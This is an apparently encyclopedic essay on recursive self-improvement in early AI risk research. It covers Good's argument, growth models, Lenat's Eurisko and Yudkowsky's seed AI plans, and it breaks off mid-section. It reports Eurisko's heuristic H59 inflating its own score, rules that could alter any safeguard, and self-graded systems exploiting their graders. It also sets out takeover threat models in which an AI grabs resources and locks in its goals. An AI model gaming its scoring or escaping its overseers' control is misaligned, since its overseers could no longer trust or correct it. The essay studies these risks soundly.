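# Recursive self-improvement in early AI risk research

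## How a machine could improve its own ability to improve

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves itself or a successor in ways that increase the ability to make further improvements. Most software that improves does not do this. A spam filter learns from the messages its users flag, but catching more spam does not make it better at designing filters. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) reserved the term for systems that also get "better at getting better".

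The idea became central to early research on AI risk, above all at the Singularity Institute (founded in 2000, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), because it implies that an AI could improve very quickly. If each gain makes the next one easier, an AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone could correct a mistake in its design.

### Good's argument

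I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave the classic statement of recursive self-improvement in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He predicted that once a machine was good enough at design, people could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. The result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

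Six years later came the version that nearly everyone quotes. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, packed the argument into three sentences, which unfold like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
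4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Most of the later dispute is about the word "unquestionably". Up to that point, Good has shown at most that one machine could design one better machine. An explosion requires each new machine to design a better one in turn, without the gains shrinking too fast or taking ever longer to arrive. The philosopher David Chalmers later named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Good gave no argument for anything like it in the passage.

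Good's argument also has a smaller gap. He compared his machine with "any man", but no one builds a computer alone. A machine could outthink every individual engineer and still be less capable than the industry that made it. Recent definitions of superintelligence are stricter for this reason. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) require a superintelligence to outperform groups of thousands of human experts working for years.

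Later writers tend to drop Good's condition that the machine be docile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, opens his technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with Good's paragraph but ends the quotation at "need ever make", just before the condition. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* ends it at the same point. The omission is odd because control was the Institute's chief worry, and Yudkowsky writes in a footnote a few pages later that the outcome depends strictly on the AI's goals.

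Good was hopeful about such a machine, and his paper begins by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. He put its value at a "megakeynes", a million times one economist's estimate of what John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, though he wasn't sure whether the value would be positive or negative. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but his argument is about what would follow if such a machine were built, so it doesn't depend on the date.

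Good's argument starts with a machine far more intelligent than people. Much of the later literature starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, including AI research, about as well as people. Good thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, but he did not say why doubling the cost would be enough. In recursive self-improvement, the human-level machine does the remaining work needed to reach ultraintelligence.

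### Once round the loop

Suppose an AI does machine-learning research, and its makers ask it for a cheaper way to train models like itself. Training sets the billions of internal numbers, or weights, on which a neural network's behaviour depends. It uses a great deal of compute, meaning the computing power used to train, run or experiment on AI.

The AI first searches for a better method, perhaps a change to the rule that adjusts the weights. It then tests the change by training two small models with the same amount of compute, one using the old method and one using the new. If the new method works better, the AI installs it in its own software or uses it to train a successor. The improved system then searches for the next method, and it should search better than the old one because it is more capable or because it takes less compute, so more copies can run. *From Existing Methods to New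 Research Ideas* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement by these last stages, in which the system takes part in modifying itself, retains the changes, and uses the revised system for the next round.

Each stage of this process can fail. Testing, for example, is easy only when a computer can check the answer. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of existing methods, reports that training on self-generated data works for code and mathematics but degrades in areas without checkable answers. It also reports that systems that grade their own work learn to exploit the grader. Genewein and colleagues regard evaluation as one of the most plausible practical barriers, since a self-improvement loop will stall or go wrong without a way to distinguish better results from worse ones.

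Recursive self-improvement usually stalls when the improved system begins the next round. Yampolskiy uses the example of an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. If someone feeds it its own source code, the first pass might make it 20 percent faster and the second 3 percent, and after a few more rounds there is nothing left to gain. The compiler has repeatedly improved itself, but the faster version has no more optimisation techniques than the slower one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also cautions that a change to one component need not improve a system's general research ability.

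Loops also differ greatly in how long one cycle takes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) estimates that redesigning an AI's scaffold (the ordinary software that feeds the model tasks and tools) takes seconds, finding a better way to do the main training run takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades. The fast loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects them to stop producing improvements soon if nothing else changes.

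### Four ways into the loop

An AI could rewrite its own code. Yudkowsky used the term "seed AI" for an AI designed from the start to understand and rewrite itself. In the mailing-list message *Re: Seed AI milestones*, Yudkowsky (2002) contrasted such a mind with the growth of human knowledge. What people learn helps them learn more, but it has not altered the hardware of human intelligence. He called this "weak" self-improvement because the thing doing the improving stays the same, and he warned against using its roughly exponential record to predict a "strong" process in which the improver changes as well.

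A machine could also design a successor instead of modifying itself. Good described this when he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, on principles he didn't care to guess at. The old system may survive alongside the new one, so "self-improvement" is a loose term here. The distinction between modifying a system and building a successor matters less for today's neural networks than it did for the programs of 2002, because most of a network's ability lies in its trained weights, and a deep change usually means training a new model.

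A third possibility is to get more hardware. Good suggested this in response to a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself out of all recognition "by acquiring new equipment". Yampolskiy would not count buying memory as recursive improvement, because it doesn't make the system better at improving itself. The system would have to invent a better kind of memory. That seems too strict for an AI that does research. With twice the compute, it can run twice as many copies or experiments, and if their discoveries pay for more compute, the process can repeat. But an AI that only buys hardware will soon be limited by other people's budgets and production schedules.

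Finally, an AI could help human researchers build the next AI. Good expected very close partnerships between people and machines to produce the best intellectual work until the ultraintelligent machine arrived, and he hoped that what these partnerships achieved by about 1980 would attract large grants. Yampolskiy classes this kind of help as "indirect" improvement and hesitates to call it self-improvement as long as the humans on the team stay unchanged.

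Good meant a machine designing its successors, with new equipment as a fallback and human partnership as a prelude, while Yudkowsky in 2002 meant an AI changing its own source code. Authors writing in 2026 are more willing to treat the partnership itself as the loop, partly because it is the form that exists. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines the self-improving system as models, laboratories, computers and staff together, and Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" even where people still do almost all of the work. Genewein and colleagues describe AI that searches for network designs, assists in chip design and helps to write research code as weak loops that are arguably already running. This broad usage can mislead, though, because an AI could write half of a laboratory's code without each gain leading to another, and AI's share of the work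 could rise even as the loop fades out.

### When a chain of improvements dies out

A small calculation shows what "fades out" means. Suppose that one improvement makes possible, on average, k further improvements, each of which makes possible k more. One original improvement then leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

and when k is below 1 this sum comes to 1/(1 − k). With k at 0.5 the total is 2, so the loop doubles the value of the original idea and stops. At 0.9 the total is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. Once k reaches 1 the sum has no limit. At k = 1.1 the tenth round brings about 2.6 improvements, the fiftieth about 117 and the hundredth nearly 14,000. A modest difference in k, from 0.9 to 1.1, separates a useful one-off boost from runaway growth.

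Yudkowsky took the multiplier from nuclear physics, where k is the average number of neutrons released by the fissions that one neutron causes. In the first human-made self-sustaining reaction, which Enrico Fermi supervised in Chicago on 2 December 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down. The level rose that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If k had been 1.0006 without these delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The multiplier determines whether a chain reaction grows, but people can react only if each step takes long enough.

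Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy. Unlike uranium bricks, which do not resist a control rod, an AI with goals might look for a way around whatever was limiting it, so its k could depend partly on its choices.

Burtsev's "recursive reproduction number" is a modern form of the multiplier. It takes the boost that a gain in AI research ability gives to later research, multiplies it by the share of that boost that survives the development process, and divides by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the boost is 6 percent, half of it survives failed tests and slow reviews, and the remaining problems have become 4 percent harder, the number is 0.75. This is below the threshold of 1, so the effect of the gain shrinks with each development cycle. In his basic model, extra money or staff speeds up progress without changing the number. Fast progress therefore does not prove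 that the threshold has been passed, and a system just above it may look ordinary for some time.

### Three kinds of growth

The multiplier counts improvements and leaves out the calendar. A second toy model puts time back in. Let I stand for an AI's ability on some scale, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dI/dt = c·I^p

The constant c sets the overall tempo. The growth exponent p expresses how strongly present ability speeds up further gains. If p is 0, a brilliant AI improves no faster than a dull one. If p is 1, doubling the ability doubles the rate of gain. Taking c = 1 and starting from I = 1 gives these values:

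| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |
| 10 | 36 | about 22,000 | none |

At time 1 the columns are still close together. By 1.9 the last column is far larger than the others, and at time 2 the formula for it gives infinity, with no value after that. The doubling times explain why. With p at 1, which is ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes 0.69 units of time. With p at 1.5, the first doubling takes 0.59 units, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29, and infinitely many of these shrinking intervals fit into two units. With p at 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the one before, going from 0.83 to 1.17 to 1.66.

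Ability keeps rising even when p is below 1, although its percentage growth rate falls. In the p = 0.5 column, it passes 2,600 by time 100. A p above 1 doesn't guarantee rapid improvement in calendar time, because c can take any positive value. With p at 1.5 and c at 0.01, ability diverges at time 200, which could mean 200 days or 200 decades. Whether the real exponent is above or below 1 has to be measured, and economists and AI researchers have recently tried to do so.

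Ord doubts that anyone working on these models takes the infinity literally, and he lists ceilings that could stop growth first, including the physical limits of silicon chips, the limits of what neural networks can do with a given amount of compute, and a shortage of training data. Even without a ceiling, true divergence would require the time for each cycle of improvement to shrink towards zero, but training runs and experiments take some minimum time. He guesses that growth will accelerate while AI takes over the research, then become a fast but steady exponential, and then plateau. The equation could still describe the accelerating part well, which is the part that matters if the plateau lies a thousandfold above human ability.

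A harder problem is that I has no agreed unit. Ord illustrates this with chess programs, which have improved at a roughly constant rate on the usual Elo rating scale. Because Elo is logarithmic, the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. The same record of play therefore gives p = 0 when measured by Elo and p = 1 when measured by odds, so an estimate of p means little unless its author specifies what I measures.

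### Takeoff

Writers on AI risk use "takeoff" to mean the transition from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI. They call it hard or fast if it takes hours to months, and soft or slow if it takes years to decades. The speed matters mostly because it affects how many chances people get to test and correct the AI. The *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a slow case in which, for fifty years after AIs reach the average human level, some people are still smarter than the machines and can keep testing their programming. In a takeoff of a few weeks, the AI probably keeps the goals it had at the start, unless it changes them itself.

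Takeoffs also differ in where they happen. A takeoff is local if one project or system pulls away from everyone else, and global if the gains spread across the economy and many actors advance together. The hard takeoff that Yudkowsky sketched in 2013 is local: a single AI rewrites its software, buys or steals time on far more computers, and moves on to new physical technology before its rivals can respond. But speed and place are separate questions, as the multiplier shows. Each improvement at either of two laboratories might lead to 0.6 further improvements in-house and, through published papers, hired staff and shared tools, to another 0.5 at the competitor. If the laboratories were cut off from each other, each one's chain of improvements would die out after a total of 2.5. Together they have a multiplier of 1.1. Burtsev proves more generally that a network of research groups can be self-amplifying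 even when none of its members is.

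## From self-modifying programs to the plan for a seed AI, 1976–2002

Researchers tried to build a self-improving program long before the Singularity Institute existed. The best-known attempt was Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat began at Stanford University in 1976. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) called it the best existing example of a seed AI. Eurisko's successes made self-improvement look practical, and its failures are still useful for understanding where the process can fail.

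### Eurisko

Eurisko grew out of Lenat's earlier program AM (Automated Mathematician). Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking for extreme cases of a concept. AM altered and combined its concepts, kept the results that scored as interesting, and worked on those next. In this way it reached the natural numbers, multiplication and the primes. But *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that AM's results began to worsen after about 200 discoveries. The share of good concepts fell from 62.5 percent to under 10 percent, and AM spent its time on concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat concluded that rules for handling sets were of little use in number theory, and AM had no way to write new ones.

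Douglas Lenat designed Eurisko to write heuristics, or rules of thumb. It stored each concept as a "unit", a record with named slots. The unit for a weapon in a war game had slots for the kind of thing it was, how well it hit at each range, and its Worth, a score from 0 to 1,000. Heuristics were units too, with slots for their conditions and actions, so a heuristic that could alter a unit could also alter another heuristic.

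*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes one such change. One of the program's general rules was that an operator that has often succeeded is worth trying to generalise. Heuristics count as operators, so Eurisko applied the rule to a much-used heuristic called H12. H12's quick test for whether it might be relevant joined several conditions with AND, and Eurisko made a copy that used OR instead. The copy passed the quick test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than the original. Eurisko deleted the copy and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. Eurisko followed each new heuristic only some of the time, tracked the results, and eventually kept that one and a variant of another. This is recursive self-improvement on a tiny scale, since the program had become slightly better at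 changing its own rules.

It took Lenat years to get that far. At first each heuristic had just two working slots, IF and THEN, and each held a large lump of Lisp code. When Eurisko altered the lumps, the new rules were almost always useless. Lenat split the two slots into dozens of smaller ones, each with a specific purpose. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, Eurisko's changes began to produce sensible rules. So the loop worked only after a human redesign, although Eurisko later proposed some new kinds of slot itself.

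Eurisko became famous for winning a tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 ships. Each ship involved about 50 choices, and the rules ran to over 100 pages. Lenat, who had never played, typed in 146 concepts from the rules and a conventional starting fleet of 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko ran some 10,000 simulated battles. After each one it compared the two fleets, turned the differences into candidate design rules, and tested those rules in further battles. The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle it lost 50 ships in four exchanges of fire, while the enemy lost 19 out of 20. Eurisko won with this fleet in July 1981 and with a very different one in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules.

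The second win is better evidence of self-improvement than the first. The new rules made many of the old designs illegal, and according to Johnson the final version of the rules came out only about a week before the contest. Lenat said that would not have been enough time to find a winning fleet in the first year. But some of the general heuristics Eurisko had kept still worked and made its second search faster, especially one that recommended going almost, but not quite, to the extreme on any design choice.

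The wins are limited evidence of Eurisko's abilities, though. Lenat reviewed the results every morning, deleting heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding ones he liked, and he credited the 1981 victory about 60 percent to himself and 40 percent to Eurisko. He also said that the program had found loopholes in the game and no real principles of naval design. Under the 1981 rules, for instance, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm.

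Eurisko also exploited loopholes in its own scoring. One of the first heuristics it wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see why it scored so high until he watched it run. Whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. He had trouble preventing such behavior because the rules could access all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually solved the problem by putting a small part of the program where the rest could not modify it, but this also meant that Eurisko could not improve that part. Another heuristic called for removing all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible, but luckily it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

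Eurisko was less successful at changing its own basic machinery. Lenat had represented the main control loop as units partly so that Eurisko could rewrite it, but every attempt produced bugs. The program also found that a fast Lisp equality test could sometimes replace a slower one, and it made that substitution in its own code. A few of these edits helped, but most broke something. Lenat compared large programs to organisms, in which a random change is far more likely to cause a fault than a useful novelty.

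Eurisko also failed to overcome the problem that had stopped AM, which was a lack of powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. In 500 hours on elementary mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting and 11 were valuable new heuristics, but none of the 11 was a powerful rule specific to either field. Ken Haase, who partly rebuilt both programs at MIT, argued in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that discovery stops when a program cannot use its new concepts as raw material for more. AM got from lists to numbers with a heuristic that turned every element of a list into the same token, making all lists of equal length identical. The result was a good stand-in for a number, but it had no structure left for the heuristic to work on, and AM never used that heuristic again. In terms of the multiplier k, AM's most important discovery led to almost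 no further discoveries of the same kind.

In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) wrote that learning programs, including Lenat's own, had trouble scaling up because they knew too little about the world. Lenat then turned to Cyc, an attempt to enter that knowledge by hand.

Yudkowsky thought AI researchers had given up on Eurisko too early, treating it as a failed hypothesis instead of reusing its parts. He guessed that they hadn't reused them because the source code was not public and the design was too complex to rebuild quickly. (A later forum post, *Found*, reports that Lenat's code for AM, and perhaps for Eurisko, has turned up in public archives.) The record fits a less hopeful reading at least as well, since Lenat had a self-modifying program, six years to develop it and large amounts of computing time, and still had to supply most of the important improvements himself.

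### Forecasts of growth to infinity

While Lenat dealt with a loop that died out, other writers worked out what would happen if one continued. Ray Solomonoff, who had taken part in the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name, published *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* in 1985. He imagined a research community of human-level AIs that takes four years to double its speed. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes two years, the one after that takes one year, and so on. These periods add up to eight years, at which point speed becomes infinite, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point".

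The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized a similar idea under the name "singularity". In his 1993 essay, reprinted online as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was less interested in growth curves than in their effect on forecasting. He wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future" because they could not describe a world run by minds greater than their own. He also thought it was probably foolish to expect human-level machines before computer hardware matched the power of the brain.

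Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of the halving series in his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*. If computing speed doubles every two years when humans do the research, he reasoned, then once AIs do it, speed should double every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the AIs experience them. The first doubling takes 24 months by the calendar, the next 12, then 6, then 3, and

24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 48.

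So computing power would go to infinity four years after AI researchers reached human level. This is the case p = 2 in the equation dI/dt = c·I^p, because each doubling of ability halves the time to the next doubling. Solomonoff's series has the same exponent but starts more slowly.

The later terms of the series are hard to believe. The eleventh doubling would take about 17 hours, during which someone would have to design and build a new generation of chips and move the AIs onto it. Faster thinking speeds up the design but does little to speed up manufacturing. The series also assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thought as the last. When Yudkowsky posted the argument to a mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson immediately objected there that computer power is not the same thing as smartness.

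Two years later Yudkowsky disowned the series as a forecast. He said he had meant it to illustrate explosive growth and positive feedback, and that it was neither a technical argument nor a plausible scenario. Nothing justified extending an eighteen-month doubling time forever. But he also thought the series was pessimistic in one respect, because it counted increases in speed but not in intelligence. In a 2008 post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he considered a more realistic case, in which Intel's engineers suddenly get much faster computers on their desks. He guessed that chips might then double in power every seventeen months instead of eighteen, since computing speed was not what limited the engineers.

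### An institute to build a seed AI

By the end of the 1990s Yudkowsky wanted to bring about what he had been forecasting. *The Plan to Singularity* sets out how to build a seed AI that would start out less intelligent than a person and redesign itself until it was far more intelligent. He thought the project should aim to finish by 2010, preferably by 2005. These were deadlines rather than the dates he thought most likely, and he set them because he feared that a war fought with nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) could wipe out humanity before self-improving AI could save it.

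Under the plan, volunteers would write the core of the AI as open-source software, as they had done with Linux. Companies would use early versions to find bugs and cut programming costs, and the profits would pay for better versions. A nonprofit with one or two full-time developers would fund the first prototype and later the final system, which would run on rented supercomputers. Yudkowsky believed that AI was naturally suited to working with source code, so he expected programming tools to come first and to contribute to the AI's own development.

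Yudkowsky founded the nonprofit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000, with funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins. He soon added a note to his plan, writing that much of it was already obsolete. The Institute would not use open source and might not need an industry, because a private team might be able to build the seed AI in three stages. He attributed this mostly to a better understanding of seed AI, which suggested that building one would take fewer resources than he had thought. That was a large change to base on theory alone, and no seed AI appeared by 2005 or 2010. The Institute meanwhile turned from building such a system to studying its dangers, and in January 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

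The early Institute published its design ideas in a long web document, *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001). Yudkowsky gave a more careful account in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a chapter written for a planned book on AGI. Most of the chapter is a theory of how general intelligence works. Part III discusses what would happen after someone built such an intelligence.

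### Weak and strong self-improvement

The central idea of Part III is to divide any process of improvement into an improver and a content base, which is the store of things the improver works on. In human evolution, natural selection is the improver and our ancestors' genes are the content base. In human culture, the brain is the improver and knowledge is the content base.

Both of these processes sped up over time, but Yudkowsky argued that neither was an early case of recursive self-improvement, because the speed-up came from the content. Once our ancestors had evolved some language, further genes for language became more useful, but natural selection itself did not improve. Culture, his example of "weak" self-improvement in the 2002 mailing-list message, fits the same pattern, because it grew for some 50,000 years while human brains stayed essentially the same. A seed AI would be strongly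 self-improving, because its content base would include its own design, and changes to that design would make the improver itself more intelligent. He knew of no process in nature that worked this way.

The equation dI/dt = c·I^p, which is not in the chapter, helps to show how growth depends on the improver. If I is the stock of knowledge, a constant improver gives p = 1, which means exponential growth. If the improver gets smarter as knowledge grows, p rises above 1, unless the problems get harder even faster, in which case p falls below 1. A strong process can therefore grow faster or slower than an exponential.

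This is why Yudkowsky would not extrapolate from human culture, which had a powerful intelligence working on it from the beginning. A seed AI would begin with a very weak one, so its progress might be slower than exponential at first and faster later. That also means the distinction gives no positive reason to expect an explosion. Such a reason would depend on how much an increase in the AI's intelligence speeds up its discovery of further improvements, which the chapter does not estimate.

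### How the AI would become the cause of its own parts

Yudkowsky expected the shift from human to machine design to be gradual. For example, programmers might write the routine an AI uses to look things up in its memory. Making the AI smarter would not improve this routine, because the AI had no part in writing it. If the AI then rewrites the routine, it becomes one of the routine's designers, and making it smarter may enable it to write a better version. Yudkowsky called this process self-encapsulation.

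A second round of this kind doesn't guarantee a third. If the AI has taken over only a few small components, the gains will be small compared with what the programmers contribute. The depth of the components also matters, because an early AI would be confined to the least important changes. It could improve its expertise in a subject by ordinary learning, but it would need more intelligence to improve the mental skills it learns with, and still more to improve the underlying code that produces those skills.

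To keep track of how far an AI has come, Yudkowsky proposed several scales, each divided into "epochs". Three of them have four steps each:

| Epoch | What the AI can do with code | Where improvements come from | Who drives progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rewrite code without changing the method it carries out | Fixed routines, which soon run out | Programmers; the AI helps no more than an optimising compiler would |
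| 2 | Change a method to suit a simple idea of what the code is for | Searches in which exponentially more compute buys linear gains | Programmers; the AI improves a handful of components |
| 3 | Invent methods and test them against simple internal measures | A steady supply of small changes; only programmers open up new kinds | Programmers' creativity, though the AI may do much of the work |
| 4 | Invent a process that adds to intelligence in a new way, and fit it into the whole | Some changes make the AI smart enough to see new kinds of change | Programmers, by a narrower margin; both sides make the same kinds of improvement |

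A system can advance on one scale without advancing on the others. An AI might write most of a project's code while people still supply all the important ideas, which would put it high on the first scale but only at the third step of the last. Eurisko was somewhere in the middle. It could invent heuristics and test them against an internal score, but Lenat usually had to introduce new kinds of improvement.

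The most important step in the middle column is from the third epoch to the fourth. In the first three, the AI makes the improvements it can already find, and someone else has to change it before it can find more. In the fourth, some of its own changes let it find new ones. Yudkowsky compared this to a ladder, on which the AI has to see enough improvements from each rung to reach the next. He also compared it to a row of dominoes, whose spacing determines how far the fall spreads, much as the multiplier k determines how far a chain of improvements continues. He added that nobody knew where open-ended self-improvement would begin or how fast it would go from there.

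He deliberately ended his scales just short of that point. In the last epoch he listed, programmers still do more than the AI. In the obvious next epoch, the AI would do as much as they do, and in the one after that, it would do more. He left these two for a separate discussion because AI researchers, embarrassed by their field's failed promises, considered talk of human-level machines nearly taboo.

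### A sense for code and other advantages

Yudkowsky thought that an AI might overtake human programmers before it matched human intelligence in general, because human brains have a large area for vision but none for software. He compared a programmer to a blind painter painting a picture one dot at a time, and thought this was why programs break so easily. An AI's designers could give it a built-in sense for code, so that it would perceive the structure of a program much as people see the shape of a chair. This sense would cover everything from a simple teaching language to the machine code of the AI's own processors. Optimising compilers already hinted at what was possible. They had taken over most low-level tuning from people, despite understanding nothing, because they are fast and never get bored.

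The sense for code was one of many advantages that artificial minds might have over brains, several of which concern hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the chips of 2002 could carry out billions of sequential steps per second. An AI would have to use much of that speed to imitate the brain's parallel wiring, but simple chains of thought might still run far faster than ours. An AI could also add computing power. In the five million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans, the front part of the brain grew about sixfold relative to what one would expect in a primate of our size. At one doubling every 18 months, computing power grows sixfold in 3.9 years. This comparison treats brain volume as computing power, though, and Yudkowsky conceded that intelligence is more a matter of software than hardware.

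Other items concern how minds inspect themselves and work together. People can think about their thoughts, but they can't observe or adjust how their brains form a memory or direct attention. They also have to divide hard problems among many people, because no one can make a single larger brain. Yudkowsky pointed out that six humans have a moderate advantage over one, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. If minds scale in this way, an AI project could put all its hardware into one big mind.

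Yudkowsky also thought that brains leave room for improvement because evolution can't make two changes that are useful together but harmful separately, and it doesn't revise basic designs. For example, the genetic code uses 64 three-letter "words" to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Evolution can't reassign the spare words, because doing so would disrupt nearly every gene that uses them unless millions of other changes happened at once. Human programmers routinely make coordinated changes like this. But evolution has also done far more work on the brain's lower levels than any team of programmers could, and Yudkowsky counted this among the advantages of humans, along with brains being "proven software".

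The list describes what might be possible for minds in general. Yudkowsky carefully distinguished this from the claim that a particular design will achieve it.

### Not a shortcut to intelligence

Yudkowsky was more cautious about self-improvement in the chapter than the Institute's reputation might suggest. He rejected the plan of writing a simple program that can modify itself and letting it bootstrap its way up to intelligence. He argued that a program with little intelligence can't understand complex systems, including itself, so it can improve only small parts of itself, and only where programmers have supplied a clear measure of success. Unless it started with substantial intelligence, it would never be more than a kind of optimising compiler. Recursive self-improvement, he wrote, is a consequence of seed AI and "not a cheap way to achieve AI". People would first have to solve general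 intelligence by other means, which he called a heroic feat. He allowed that a process without general intelligence might in theory also produce it, since evolution had, but he thought this the worse strategy.

Laboratories in 2026 have reached capable AI by a different route. They mostly improve a model by training a successor, and existing models help with the code and experiments. These models learned to program from human code and extensive practice, without a purpose-built sense for code, and they do not improve by reading and rewriting their own design line by line.

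Although Yudkowsky was cautious about the start, he argued that once AI reached human level, it was unlikely to stay there for long. He saw no reason to think that humans sit at a natural limit, since we are just the first species on Earth intelligent enough to ask the question. For AI to stop at our level, every path to further progress would have to be blocked at exactly the same point, which he thought was too much of a coincidence. He called human-equivalent AI a "chimera" and expected machines to be either clearly below us or clearly above us.

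This is a good argument against a ceiling at the human level, but a weaker one about speed, because progress could slow down near that level without any coincidence. On Yudkowsky's own account, human programmers drive the early epochs. Their help would matter less as the AI approached and passed their ability, so the nature of the project means the AI would have to start driving its own development near human level. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how large the gaps are between one improvement and the next.

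In 2002 Yudkowsky still presented seed AI as a goal. He wrote that he was working towards it because civilisation would benefit greatly from minds beyond the human range and would soon need them to survive. By then he had also begun to write about what such a mind might do if its makers got its goals wrong.

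## Why the Singularity Institute saw self-improvement as the main danger, 2001–2012

In June 2001, less than a year after its founding, the Singularity Institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a nearly book-length guide to giving a seed AI good goals. Yudkowsky used the name "Friendly AI" for an AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them, however advanced it becomes. He still intended to build one, which would serve as a "Transition Guide" by developing nanotechnology safely and helping humanity through the transition to whatever came afterwards.

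By the end of the decade the Institute had changed how it described itself. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) gave its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The Institute still thought self-improvement could be just as powerful, but if a small team could start a process that nobody could match, nobody might be able to stop it either. Yudkowsky had already written in 2001 that success and failure would both have arbitrarily large consequences. Over the decade, the Institute put more emphasis on how easily a design that looked safe could fail.

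### From design guide to warning

*Creating Friendly AI* treats the danger largely as a matter of safety margins. Yudkowsky gave the example of a toll bridge, where a cautious revenue forecaster assumes half the expected traffic, but a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, mostly heavy trucks. Similarly, a cautious forecaster of AI might assume that self-improvement will be slow and need human help, and that someone can always shut the AI down. A cautious designer has to assume a takeoff of hours or weeks, an AI with its own nanotechnology, and no chance to recover from a serious mistake in the first version.

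Yudkowsky supported this with a rough calculation. A faulty traffic-control AI would endanger a few million people, while a superhuman AI could affect billions. Counting lives alone, a 0.1 percent chance of the superhuman AI deserves as much attention as the certainty of the faulty traffic-control AI. He didn't fully accept this arithmetic, but he thought it showed that the stakes should influence which scenarios people prepare for. He also thought a very rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome, though the case for preparing requires only that it be possible.

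In the guide, Yudkowsky was fairly hopeful about meeting this standard. He expected programmers to make mistakes, and wanted an AI with the goal of learning what friendliness meant, so that it would help find and fix them. He advised readers not to give up too soon on designing for the worst case, since it might not take as much effort as they expected.

Five years later, Yudkowsky asked people to redirect links from *Creating Friendly AI* to its replacement, a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. The finished chapter, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky 2008), opens with a warning that people may conclude too early that they understand AI. He pointed out that astronomers can't build a star from hydrogen, but unlike AI researchers, they don't have a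 reputation for promising to.

The 2010 summary still promised large benefits from AI, and the Institute's main approach remained promoting Friendly AI. The summary described a restrictive global treaty as unlikely to work, because AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make the treaty hard to enforce.

### The argument in five steps

Across these documents, the Institute's case comes to this:

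1. An AI's abilities could grow faster than people can respond.
2. An AI that behaves well while it is weak may behave badly once it is strong.
3. Almost any goal makes resources useful to an AI, including resources that people need to live.
4. An AI that rewrites itself will try to keep its present goals, so early mistakes become permanent.
5. The first AI past some threshold may decide what happens to everyone else.

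The Institute presented all this as the danger of an intelligence explosion, but much of it would apply to a powerful AI that had never improved itself.

### Faster than people can respond

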